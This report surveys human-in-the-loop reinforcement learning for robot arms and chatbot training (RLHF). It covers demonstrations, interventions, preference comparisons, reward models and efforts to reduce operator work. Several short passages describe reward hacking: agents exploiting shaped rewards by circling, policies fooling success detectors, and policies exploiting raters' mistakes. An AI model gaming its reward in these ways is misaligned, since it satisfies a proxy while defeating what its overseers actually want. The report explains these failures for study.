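# Limits of human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning in the real world: scale, human bias and validation

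## How people take part in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher in future. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, people supply part of what the system learns from during training by demonstrating the task, correcting the system's attempts, or comparing or grading its outputs. Engineers use the method mainly to train robot arms in assembly work on real hardware and to train the language models behind chatbots to answer in ways that people prefer. The version used for chatbots is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

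### States, actions and rewards

For example, a robot arm may have to push a plug into a socket. Several times a second, the arm's computer reads two camera images, the position and tilt of the gripper, and how far the gripper is open. These readings make up the *state*. The computer then issues an *action*, typically a small movement of the gripper, and the arm's movement leads to a new state. The *policy* is the learned rule that picks the next action from the state. An attempt ends when the plug is in or time runs out. In the plug and USB experiments of *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the time limit is 300 steps.

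The *reward* is the number that training tries to make as large as possible over time. The simplest reward for the plug is 1 at the step where it sits fully in the socket and 0 at every other step. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots+\gamma^H r_H\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_0$ is the reward at the starting step, $r_1$ is the reward at the next step, and so on up to $H$, the attempt's last step. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over many attempts with that policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, seating the plug at step 50 is worth about 0.61 and seating it at step 250 about 0.08, so a policy that seats the plug sooner scores higher.

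A reward that arrives only at the end gives little guidance about the two hundred movements before it. Most robot systems therefore also train a *critic*, a learned estimate of how much future reward an action will bring in a given state (also called a Q-function). After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. High estimates gradually spread backwards from the final push to the movements that line the plug up, and then to those that bring it near the socket. The policy shifts towards actions the critic scores highly. Many of these algorithms are "off-policy", meaning that they can learn from stored steps that the current policy did not produce (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A person's movements can therefore serve as training data alongside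 the robot's own.

All of this assumes that someone has specified the reward, which is hard for real tasks. Rewarding only success is accurate, but an arm that moves at random may never seat the plug and so never learn anything. The usual remedy, reward shaping, rewards partial progress, such as every millimetre the plug moves closer to the socket. But then the arm also gets rewarded for hovering beside the hole or jamming the plug against the faceplate. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that shaping tends to reward behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself, and the agent learns to exploit this. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (Taylor, 2023) describes a bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that circled for reward and never finished its task.

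A machine cannot always detect whether an attempt has succeeded. In the plug task in *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026), the base camera's image may not show that the plug is still slightly out, but a person standing by can tell. The system treats the person's verdict as the truth about whether an attempt succeeded. Success is harder to check for a chatbot, since no instrument measures whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Taylor concludes that people are part of every reinforcement learning project because they choose its states, actions and reward. Retzlaff and colleagues (2024) take the same position in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

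### Four kinds of human input

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon et al., 2020) proposed a common way to interpret what people do during training. It treats each human input as a choice from a set of options, and the choice as evidence about the reward the person has in mind. The kinds of input differ in what the set contains.

In a *demonstration*, an operator (a person who supervises a robot in training and can take control of it) chooses among all the paths the arm could take. The operator steers the arm through the insertion, and the recording captures one complete route. It does not show how to recover from states the operator never entered, such as the plug being wedged in at an angle. A policy that merely copies the recording will reach such states sooner or later, because each small error makes the next more likely. Kaufmann and colleagues add that one cannot in general infer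 from demonstrations the reward behind them, that it is hard to outdo the demonstrator by copying, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

In an *intervention*, a person takes control from the policy, acts, and hands control back. For example, when a plug wedges, the operator backs it off, straightens it and lets the policy resume. This supplies a good action in the kind of state that demonstrations miss. The timing is also informative, because people tend to step in when the policy is doing badly. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for dexterous manipulation, uses the operator's actions to supervise the policy directly and the timing of the takeover to alter the reward. But the operator gives no reason for stepping in, and a stretch without interventions is ambiguous, since the operator may have been satisfied or slow to react. The corrections can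 also be poor. *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots that are complex to steer, treats them as a mixture of good and bad.

A *comparison* requires much less of the person. A rater (someone who compares or grades a system's outputs) watches two attempts and picks the better one, and need not be able to insert a plug by remote control. Kaufmann and colleagues report that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and less prone to inconsistency. However, one pick between two attempts provides at most one bit of information, and doesn't show how much better the chosen attempt was or at which moment it became better. If the cable also happened to lie to the left in the better attempts, a model trained on few comparisons may learn to associate the cable's position with success.

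A *grade* is a judgement of one output on its own, given as pass or fail or as a number on a scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises a rating as the choice of a number from a fixed range for a given attempt. Pass or fail works well for inserting a plug. A mark out of ten is less reliable because the rater needs a standard to compare the attempt against, and according to Kaufmann and colleagues, absolute feedback generally depends on an unspoken baseline policy. A clumsy success that earns an eight in the first hour of training may earn a five in the third. Neither kind of grade, when given for a whole attempt, shows which steps deserved the credit.

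### An operator corrects a robot

Two standard pipelines use these inputs. In robotics, training often starts from a set of demonstrations or from a policy that imitates them. The robot then practises on the real task while an operator watches with a hand controller within reach. Liu and colleagues have the operator steer the arm when it strays, label each attempt a success or a failure, and trigger a reset when the arm is stuck or in danger.

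Liu and colleagues add the corrections to the training data using a method from HIL-SERL, the system that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The computer keeps two stores of recorded steps, one for demonstrations and one for practice. Steps that the policy produced by itself go only into the practice store, while steps from an intervention go into both. Each training update draws half its examples from each store, which gives human steps far more weight than their number would. If the demonstration store holds 1,000 steps and the practice store 20,000, an update is about twenty times as likely to draw any given human step as any given step of the robot's own.

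Even with this weight, the critic still scores human steps by what follows. If an operator's correction tends to end in a jammed plug, it earns little reward and the critic's estimate for that movement falls, so the policy can in principle end up better than the person who corrected it. This safeguard is only as good as the success check, which the operator performs in the system of Liu and colleagues.

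### Raters train a reward model

RLHF is used when nobody can write down or measure the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts which output people would prefer. Finally, developers train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, the company used roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the last step.

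The reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}+e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here, $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The reward model gives answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If $y_1$ scores 1 point higher, the rater picks it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every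 score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it lowers the quantity $-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. The same formula works for the robot arm, with two recorded attempts in place of the two answers. The formula assumes that every answer has one true strength and that disagreement among raters is noise around it. When 73% of raters prefer one answer, the formula gives that answer a lead of 1, whether all the raters were slightly unsure or two groups wanted opposite things.

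The last step trains the policy against the fitted reward model, with a penalty for moving far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the policy's probability distribution over answers to $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before this step. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers the policy now gives, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this change. If the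 policy has become ten times as likely as before to give its present answers, the divergence is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the average score must have risen by more than 0.23 to outweigh the penalty.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want and is fitted to a limited set of answers. Its scores are unreliable for answers very different from those, so a policy trained to maximise them can score highly with answers nobody wants. In this report, *optimisation pressure* means how far training pushes a policy away from its starting point towards higher reward. A small $\beta$ allows a lot of optimisation pressure.

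The two pipelines expose training to human error at different points. The reward can correct for an operator's clumsy movement, which is only one piece of training data, but a rater's mistaken preference becomes part of the reward itself, and no later step in the classic recipe corrects it. Present-day language models can partly avoid this problem. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process in which models also learn from rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Where no program can check the answer, human preferences still determine the reward.

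### What makes a setting dynamic

Both pipelines produce a policy that fits the conditions it was trained in. A setting is *dynamic* if those conditions keep changing after training, and the resulting difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use is a *distribution shift*. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that everyday environments vary so much that a deployed robot will eventually mishandle a situation, however large its training set.

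For the plug, the obvious changes are physical. *RoboSnap* (2026) tests policies on a real robot under six such changes, one at a time: the object moves by about 10 centimetres, clutter appears on the table, the room light goes off, a tablecloth covers the surface, the camera moves, or the arm starts from a different pose. Changes can also come during an attempt. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran fourteen pretrained robot policies in simulation through 8,000 pairs of attempts. The two attempts in each pair were identical until something changed in one of them. Success fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. Moving the target or its destination generally lowered success more than changing the light.

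People cannot reliably judge how much a change will affect a policy by how drastic it looks. The simulated policies in *RoboLab* (2026) still succeeded in 90 to 100% of attempts when the light varied 500-fold, but often failed unless the wrist camera stayed close to its usual position. On a real arm, *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) found that dimming the room to about an eleventh of its former brightness barely darkened the recorded images, so the policy's input hardly changed. Worn hardware can change the result of a familiar action even when the images look the same, as when a slack gripper lets a plug slip. Taylor suggests that after a large change of this kind, one might want to retrain from scratch.

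People's preferences also change, which can leave the reward out of date. A factory may decide, for example, that unscratched pins now matter more than speed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this preference drift and gives the example of a user who has a new favourite drink. *HorizonBench* (2026) points out that a reward model that still relies on the old preference will keep ranking answers by it.

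A system should follow a person's considered change of mind and ignore a careless answer, but the two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same label. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked just over 400 people, in three to five sessions spread over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When shown the same pair again, participants changed their answer around 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. For participants whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable, models trained on their choices predicted them less accurately over time. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others just varied.

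### Three views of the method

Researchers hold three views on the limits of human involvement in this kind of training. The first is that a little guidance is enough, as in HIL-SERL, where people provide some demonstrations and an hour or two of well-timed corrections, and the robot learns the rest through its own practice. The second is that people should leave daily training altogether, as in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, which replaces the operator's interventions with automatic ones. The third is that human judgement is itself the limit, since people still choose the reward and decide what counts as success even when no operator is present, and a policy may learn to exploit their mistakes. The disagreement depends on questions that evidence can at least partly settle: whether human effort falls as tasks and robots multiply or merely moves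 elsewhere, whether people's errors cancel out or training amplifies them, whether results from laboratories and simulated people hold in real settings with real people, and what testing would justify trust in a policy once its surroundings have changed.

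## The case that a small amount of human guidance is enough

Many researchers who build learning robots argue that a policy needs people mostly at the start of training. A few demonstrations and corrections get a robot arm past the stage where random movements earn no reward. Once the arm sometimes succeeds, it can learn from the difference between its own successes and failures. On this view, the policy needs less help as it improves and may end up doing the task better than the person who helped train it.

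### Seven hundred comparisons

Early support for this view came from simulation. Reinforcement learning often takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could grade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore asked people to judge less than 1% of what the policy did and trained a reward model to grade the rest. Raters watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds on average to pick the better one.

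The main test used eight simulated robot tasks with known rewards, which the researchers hid from the policies and used to score them. With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. The researchers also tried a simulated teacher, a program that stands in for a human rater and here always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On most tasks, human comparisons were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient. But on a task with a four-legged robot, people did clearly better, apparently because the researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

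These results come from a single run per task with human raters, and for two of the tasks the rater was one of the researchers. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policies improved a lot on most of the seven games, but on Qbert the policy never got past the first level.

Christiano and colleagues also asked for fewer comparisons as training went on. The rate fell in inverse proportion to the number of steps completed, so if it is $c/t$ at step $t$, the number of comparisons between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$ is

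$$\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\frac{c}{t}\,dt = c\,\ln\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

Each doubling of the training length therefore requires the same number of human comparisons, whether from 1 million steps to 2 million or from 10 million to 20 million.

However, the rate never reaches zero. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the policy later reached situations that no one had judged, and the reward model rated them inaccurately. In Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. They still thought the feedback was cheap, since five hours of comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

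### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

A real robot arm cannot practise for thousands of hours, so human guidance has to shorten the practice. HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues built at the University of California, Berkeley, does this in a fixed sequence of steps.

The operator first steers the arm by remote control for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of a completed task and 1,000 of an incomplete one. The researchers use these to train a success detector, which classifies camera images by whether the task is done. The detector's output serves as the reward, and it is typically correct on more than 95% of test examples.

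The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Next, the arm practises, choosing an action ten times a second. The operator meanwhile watches and takes over with a 3D mouse if the arm gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot recover from. The recorded steps go into the two stores described earlier, and each update samples equally from both.

An update changes the critic and the policy in turn. The critic $Q$ changes so as to reduce the error

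$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-(r+\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a'))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ and $a$ are a stored state and action, $r$ is the reward that followed, and $s'$ is the next state. $\bar{Q}$ is a lagging copy of the critic, which keeps the target from changing abruptly. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high $Q$, with a bonus for varied actions so that it keeps exploring.

The action $a'$ is the one the current policy would choose in state $s'$, which may differ from what the operator did next. This makes the learning off-policy, so an old human correction can stay useful after the policy outperforms the person who made it. Suppose an operator frees a wedged plug and then takes a slow route to the socket. As the policy gets better at the last stretch, the critic's estimate of the value of freeing the plug rises, because it now reflects the faster finish the policy could achieve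 from there.

Luo and colleagues advise operators to step in often at first and less as the policy improves, making specific corrections and otherwise letting the arm explore. They advise against repeated long takeovers that carry the arm all the way to success. These make the critic's value estimates too high, presumably because it counts successes that the policy could not yet have reached alone.

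### What the robots achieved

Luo and colleagues trained robots to fit memory cards and drives into a motherboard, assemble an IKEA shelf, mount a car dashboard, thread a timing belt over pulleys, flip an object in a pan and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. Each trained policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Assembling the whole shelf, which chains three policies, succeeded in all 10 trials. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6.

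For comparison, the researchers trained policies by imitation using HG-DAgger (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018). It improves on an older method, DAgger, in which the learner encounters its own mistakes and an expert, who is not fully in control, supplies the right action for each situation. Kelly and colleagues argued that this is less safe and tends to produce worse labels, because people steer badly when they can't feel the machine respond. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over and then has full control, and the policy learns to copy what the person did. HIL-SERL uses the same kind of takeover but learns from it by reinforcement.

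| Task | Training time (hours) | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL | Time to finish, HG-DAgger → HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s → 4.8 s |
| Fitting a drive | 1 | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s → 3.3 s |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s → 4.2 s |
| Mounting a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s → 8.8 s |
| Threading a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s → 7.2 s |

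HG-DAgger received as many demonstrations and practice attempts as HIL-SERL and a comparable number of corrections. The imitation policies succeeded 49.7% of the time across all tasks. Two of those tasks used plain imitation instead of HG-DAgger, with 50 demonstrations for the whip and 200 for the pan, since an operator can hardly correct a whip during the stroke. HIL-SERL also learned the whip task without live corrections, from 30 demonstrations and practice.

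The intervention rate, the share of steps during which a person is in control, fell to 0% in the HIL-SERL runs that Luo and colleagues plotted. It did not fall consistently under HG-DAgger. A falling rate is weak evidence on its own that a policy no longer needs help, because the operator decides when to step in and is instructed to do so less and less. The test trials are better evidence of this.

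In further runs on three of the tasks, the robot never succeeded without human data. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of trials on the memory card task, 0% on the dashboard task and 100% on the pan task. For the two precise assembly tasks, corrections at the points where the policy failed therefore helped more than a tenfold increase in demonstrations. The pan task, which involved flipping an object, didn't need corrections. Other researchers have had mixed results with HIL-SERL, as a later section discusses.

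### Why practice can surpass the operator

Imitation training measures how much the policy's actions differ from the operator's. A policy with zero error behaves exactly like the operator, including the hesitations, and this measure does not reward doing the task faster or more reliably.

HIL-SERL's reward strongly favours speed, even if nobody has demonstrated it. In the memory card task, the discount factor is 0.97 and the arm takes ten steps a second. At the start of an attempt, a success after 8.3 seconds, the average time with imitation, is worth $0.97^{83}$, or about 0.08. A success after 4.8 seconds is worth $0.97^{48}$, or about 0.23. Across all tasks with a measured time, the average fell from 9.6 seconds with imitation to 5.4 with HIL-SERL.

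Operators are also inconsistent. One may back a jammed card out while another wiggles it, and a policy trained to imitate them has to reproduce both. A critic can learn which method usually succeeds. Luo and colleagues expect reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation to grow as corrections get worse, which is more likely in difficult tasks.

The researchers looked for signs of this process in the memory card task by plotting the gripper's positions during training. Under HIL-SERL, the positions gradually formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot. When the researchers added small random changes to the actions, the critic's estimates varied most inside the funnel, so the critic had learned where a slightly different movement would spoil the attempt. Under HG-DAgger, the positions stayed more scattered. This evidence comes from one task and doesn't prove the explanation, but it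 is consistent with it. The policies also learned to recover when something went wrong. When the researchers forced a gripper open in the middle of the dashboard task, the arms grasped the part again and carried on.

### From single tasks to pretrained models

HIL-SERL trains a small network from scratch for every task, but the robotics company Physical Intelligence has applied the same idea to vision-language-action models, large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *π\*0.6* (2025), the post announcing the company's first model trained this way, compares the training to learning to assemble boxes by being shown how, being corrected as you try, and then practising. According to the company, demonstrations alone easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but rarely every time.

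Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the training method, which the company calls Recap, in *π\*0.6*. The company first pretrains the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then adapts it to one task with further demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert operator takes over to correct mistakes. The company retrains the model on all the data collected so far and can repeat the cycle.

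Retraining depends on a value function, a model that estimates from the current camera images how many steps remain until success. Unlike HIL-SERL's critic, it rates the situation and not a particular action. Each step costs a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. To judge what the robot did over the next $N$ steps, Recap computes the *advantage*:

$$A_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

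Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, and $V(o_t)$ is the value function's estimate, which is about minus the number of steps left. If the estimate is 100 steps left, and 50 steps later it is 30, the advantage is $-50-30+100=20$. The robot is 20 steps further along than expected, so it did something right. If the estimate after those 50 steps is still 90, the advantage is −40.

Recap then trains the model on all the attempts, good and bad, with a short text label in the input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is deployed, the label is always positive, which steers the model towards the better actions in its training data. This avoids some of the calculations that make standard reinforcement learning hard to apply to such large models.

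Recap always labels human corrections as positive, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is reasonable only if experts correct well. HIL-SERL's critic can assign a low value to a correction that does not lead to success, a safeguard that Recap lacks.

The company tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. On the espresso task and the most varied laundry task, training on the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. The final models succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except the most varied laundry task. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another assembled boxes that a factory used for its products.

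In the separate experiments, the robots improved without any corrections. In T-shirt and shorts folding, two rounds of 300 attempts each raised the number of successes per hour by 50%. In a stricter test, the shirt had to end up with its collar facing up, and the robot started from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

Box assembly took more help, with two rounds that each had 600 attempts without an operator's corrections and 360 with them. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. At five minutes per attempt, the two rounds would take 160 hours of robot time. That is little compared with the pretraining data but much more than HIL-SERL's hour or two, though box assembly is a much longer task.

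Amin and colleagues use human corrections only to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself, and leave the robot to learn the fine detail through practice. Takeovers disrupt the robot's work, and even experts can't keep the quality of their corrections constant or use them to improve something as subtle as overall speed.

### The successors of 2026

Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, return to quick training on the robot, now with a pretrained model underneath. They freeze the large model and compress its internal reading of the scene into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". A small policy and critic learn from this token within minutes or hours. The large model supplies a draft of the next movements, and the small policy changes the draft to maximise

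$$Q(x,a)-\beta\,\lVert a-\tilde{a}\rVert^2$$

where $x$ combines the token with the robot's own position readings, $\tilde{a}$ is the draft and $a$ the revised movement. The second term penalises large departures from the draft, much as the penalty in RLHF holds a language model near its starting point. When the researchers removed it, performance dropped more than with any other change they tried.

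They applied this only to the most delicate 5 to 20 seconds of four tasks: driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. With 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, this phase became up to three times faster, and success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. In the Ethernet task, half of the policy's insertions were faster than any of the expert operators' demonstrations. The policy had started to press the connector in and wiggle it slightly when it caught, which no operator had done in the demonstrations. This is the clearest evidence that a policy can learn a technique through practice that its teachers did not use.

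Both Recap and the RL token produce a separate specialist for each task. Physical Intelligence's general model from April 2026 was meant to remove that restriction. *π0.7* (2026) reports that this single model matched the success rates of the Recap specialists on laundry, espresso and boxes, and sometimes worked faster. The company trained it on the specialists' recorded attempts, with notes on each attempt's speed and quality, so the human effort that went into each specialist also helped train one model for all of the tasks.

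The general model can also take guidance in words. The company had collected no demonstrations of putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, and when asked to do it, the robot completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several of these sessions, the company trained another model to give the step-by-step instructions, and the robot no longer needed the person's help.

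The need for human help can also fall without reinforcement learning. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence reported results for a model that had learned to fold laundry by imitation. Adding data from Weave, a partner that uses Physical Intelligence's models for this task, halved the number of interventions per load. More data of the right kind can therefore explain part of a falling intervention rate.

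### What the case assumes

All these systems need an operator who can watch the robot throughout training, anticipate problems, and steer well enough for the robot to learn from the corrections. This takes experience. The operators whom Physical Intelligence compared with its general model had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots remotely.

The systems also need a reliable way to judge each attempt. A camera can show whether a memory card is in its slot, but even then the success detectors in HIL-SERL were right on only 95 to 99% of test examples. Training favours whatever the detector accepts, so a policy could learn to produce images that the detector wrongly accepts. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples of the detector's mistakes where necessary. For folded laundry, Amin and colleagues had people judge several aspects of quality and combined their judgments into one verdict.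 In the experiments with the RL token, the operator signalled success by hand.

Someone also has to reset the scene after each attempt. HIL-SERL uses a scripted movement where possible, but a person reset the timing belt. That run lasted 108,000 steps, with at most 200 per attempt, so the person must have reset the belt at least 540 times in six hours, or about once every 40 seconds. The intervention rate excludes resets, so it can fall to zero while someone is still working beside the robot. The training times for the RL token also exclude this work. In the Ethernet task, five minutes of data from the delicate phase took about 40 minutes to collect.

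The strongest results also come from narrow conditions. Luo and colleagues varied the starting position by a few centimetres in most tasks and did not test their policies in unstructured environments. They were unsure whether the method would work for much longer tasks. The Recap tasks are longer and more varied, but they start from a pretrained model that already does something sensible.

Researchers at Physical Intelligence think much of the remaining human work could be automated. Xu and colleagues suggest that reward models could score the attempts and that progress predictors could determine when to switch between policies. Amin and colleagues propose that a higher-level model could plan how to reset the scene.

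## The case for taking people out of daily training

In HIL-SERL, one operator watches one arm for as long as it trains. Researchers who want people out of daily training accept that this works, but they object that the supply of skilled operators cannot grow as fast as the number of robots, so the method stops scaling when operators run out. The same limit applies to language models on a larger scale. If a model produces a million answers during training and a rater needs a minute for each, reading them all takes about 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person.

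Human attention is also uneven. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* lists fatigue, inconsistent response times and labour costs among the drawbacks of relying on operators. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, by Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), six operators each tried to pack a phone into its box 20 times by remote control. The best operator succeeded 19 times and the worst 5.

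Yu and colleagues also found that corrections can make a policy worse. A policy trained on demonstrations assembled a stool in 63.3% of attempts. After further training with HG-DAgger on corrections from a single robot, it succeeded in only 1.7% of attempts on two other robots, perhaps because it had adapted to one machine and one operator's habits. With eight supervised robots, success rose to 80.0%, but with 16 it fell back to 63.3%. The researchers suggest that this drop may have occurred because people can monitor and correct only so many robots, though the data also changed in other ways.

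The case is stronger if much of an operator's work is routine, because a program can then do it.

### One demonstration instead of an operator

*One Demonstration Is Enough* (July 2026) tests this idea with a system called AutoSERL. Its developers first listed the situations in which HIL-SERL's operators step in. The arm may hover around one spot with ever smaller movements, head away from the target because the critic's estimates are wrong, run into an obstacle, or jam near the target. AutoSERL handles these situations with geometric rules based on one recorded demonstration.

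A person records the demonstration and marks two points on it. One is a safe position to retreat to, and the other is a position where the held object is in stable contact with the target. Three rules then do the operator's work:

- **A sliding window keeps the arm on course.** The window is a stretch of the demonstration that moves forward by one recorded position at each step. The computer finds the position in the window closest to the gripper. If that position is more than 2 cm away and lies ahead on the path, a motion planner moves the arm to within 5 mm of it. An arm that dithers falls behind the window, which then pulls it forward.
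- **A recovery routine frees a stuck arm.** If the arm is between the two marked points and has advanced less than 5 mm along the demonstration in 20 steps, the planner takes it back to the safe position. The arm then replays the recorded movements up to the point of contact.
- **A stopping rule switches the help off.** Once the policy completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, it trains without help from then on.

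The stopping rule matters because automatic help can do harm. When the developers removed it in the drawer task, success peaked after about 19,500 steps and then fell. They suggest that the policy came to depend on the corrections, and that the recovery routine sometimes misclassified small movements as a stuck arm. Yet without the recovery routine, AutoSERL learned two insertion tasks less well than with no help at all, because the window could steer the arm into positions it couldn't escape.

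The developers tested the trained policies without help, in 50 attempts on each of six tasks, and AutoSERL's policies succeeded every time. SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, combines demonstrations with practice but has no interventions, and it did much worse in the same training time, even with 20 demonstrations. The developers also measured how long HIL-SERL needed to reach 50 successes in 50 attempts.

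| Task | AutoSERL, minutes to 50/50 | HIL-SERL, minutes to 50/50 | SERL's successes in AutoSERL's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB stick | 8 | 6 | 20/50 |
| Inserting a plug | 8 | 8 | 0/50 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0/50 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6/50 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0/50 |
| Opening a drawer with a hook | 45 | 45 | 0/50 |

AutoSERL does more than copy its demonstration. In the plug task, the demonstration took 99 steps and the trained policy took 54.

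These conditions, however, suited AutoSERL. Every attempt in the main comparison began from the same position, so one recorded path was always relevant. In a separate test, the developers varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm. AutoSERL still beat SERL, but they left AutoSERL's help on throughout training and did not include HIL-SERL in the test. All six tasks involved one held object and one target. People still chose the thresholds by hand and labelled every attempt as a success or failure. In the plug task, both larger and smaller values of the two distance thresholds slowed learning.

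AutoSERL did less well when another team tested it on five tasks, including towel folding and wiping a whiteboard. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in 83.7% of attempts on average, with a person in control for 54.0% of training. AutoSERL's policies succeeded in 73.7%, with a person in control for 14.3%. AutoSERL cut the share of training under human control by about three quarters, but its success rate was ten percentage points lower. The gap in success was widest on ring transfer, where AutoSERL scored 53.3% and HIL-SERL 83.3%.

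Recovery that draws on more than one recording did better. *UniIntervene* (2026) learns from past human interventions how to recover, and leaves to people only the cases it cannot resolve. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it matched HIL-SERL's average success with a person in control for 18.8% of training. Their own system, UniIntervene++, learns when to switch between the policy, a return to the demonstrated path and a set of programmed movements. It regularly lets the policy act alone to measure how much help the policy still needs. Its average success was 89.7%, with a person in control for 0.8% of training. Lin and colleagues had an interest in this result, but the comparison suggests that AutoSERL's fixed rules are a weak form of automatic recovery.

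### Robots that learn from one another's successes

A fleet of robots records thousands of ways to do a task, compared with one in a single demonstration. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues introduced Collective Experience Learning, in which many robots run a shared policy and pool their recordings to improve it. People first train the policy with demonstrations and corrections. After that, operators only label each attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and watch for safety problems.

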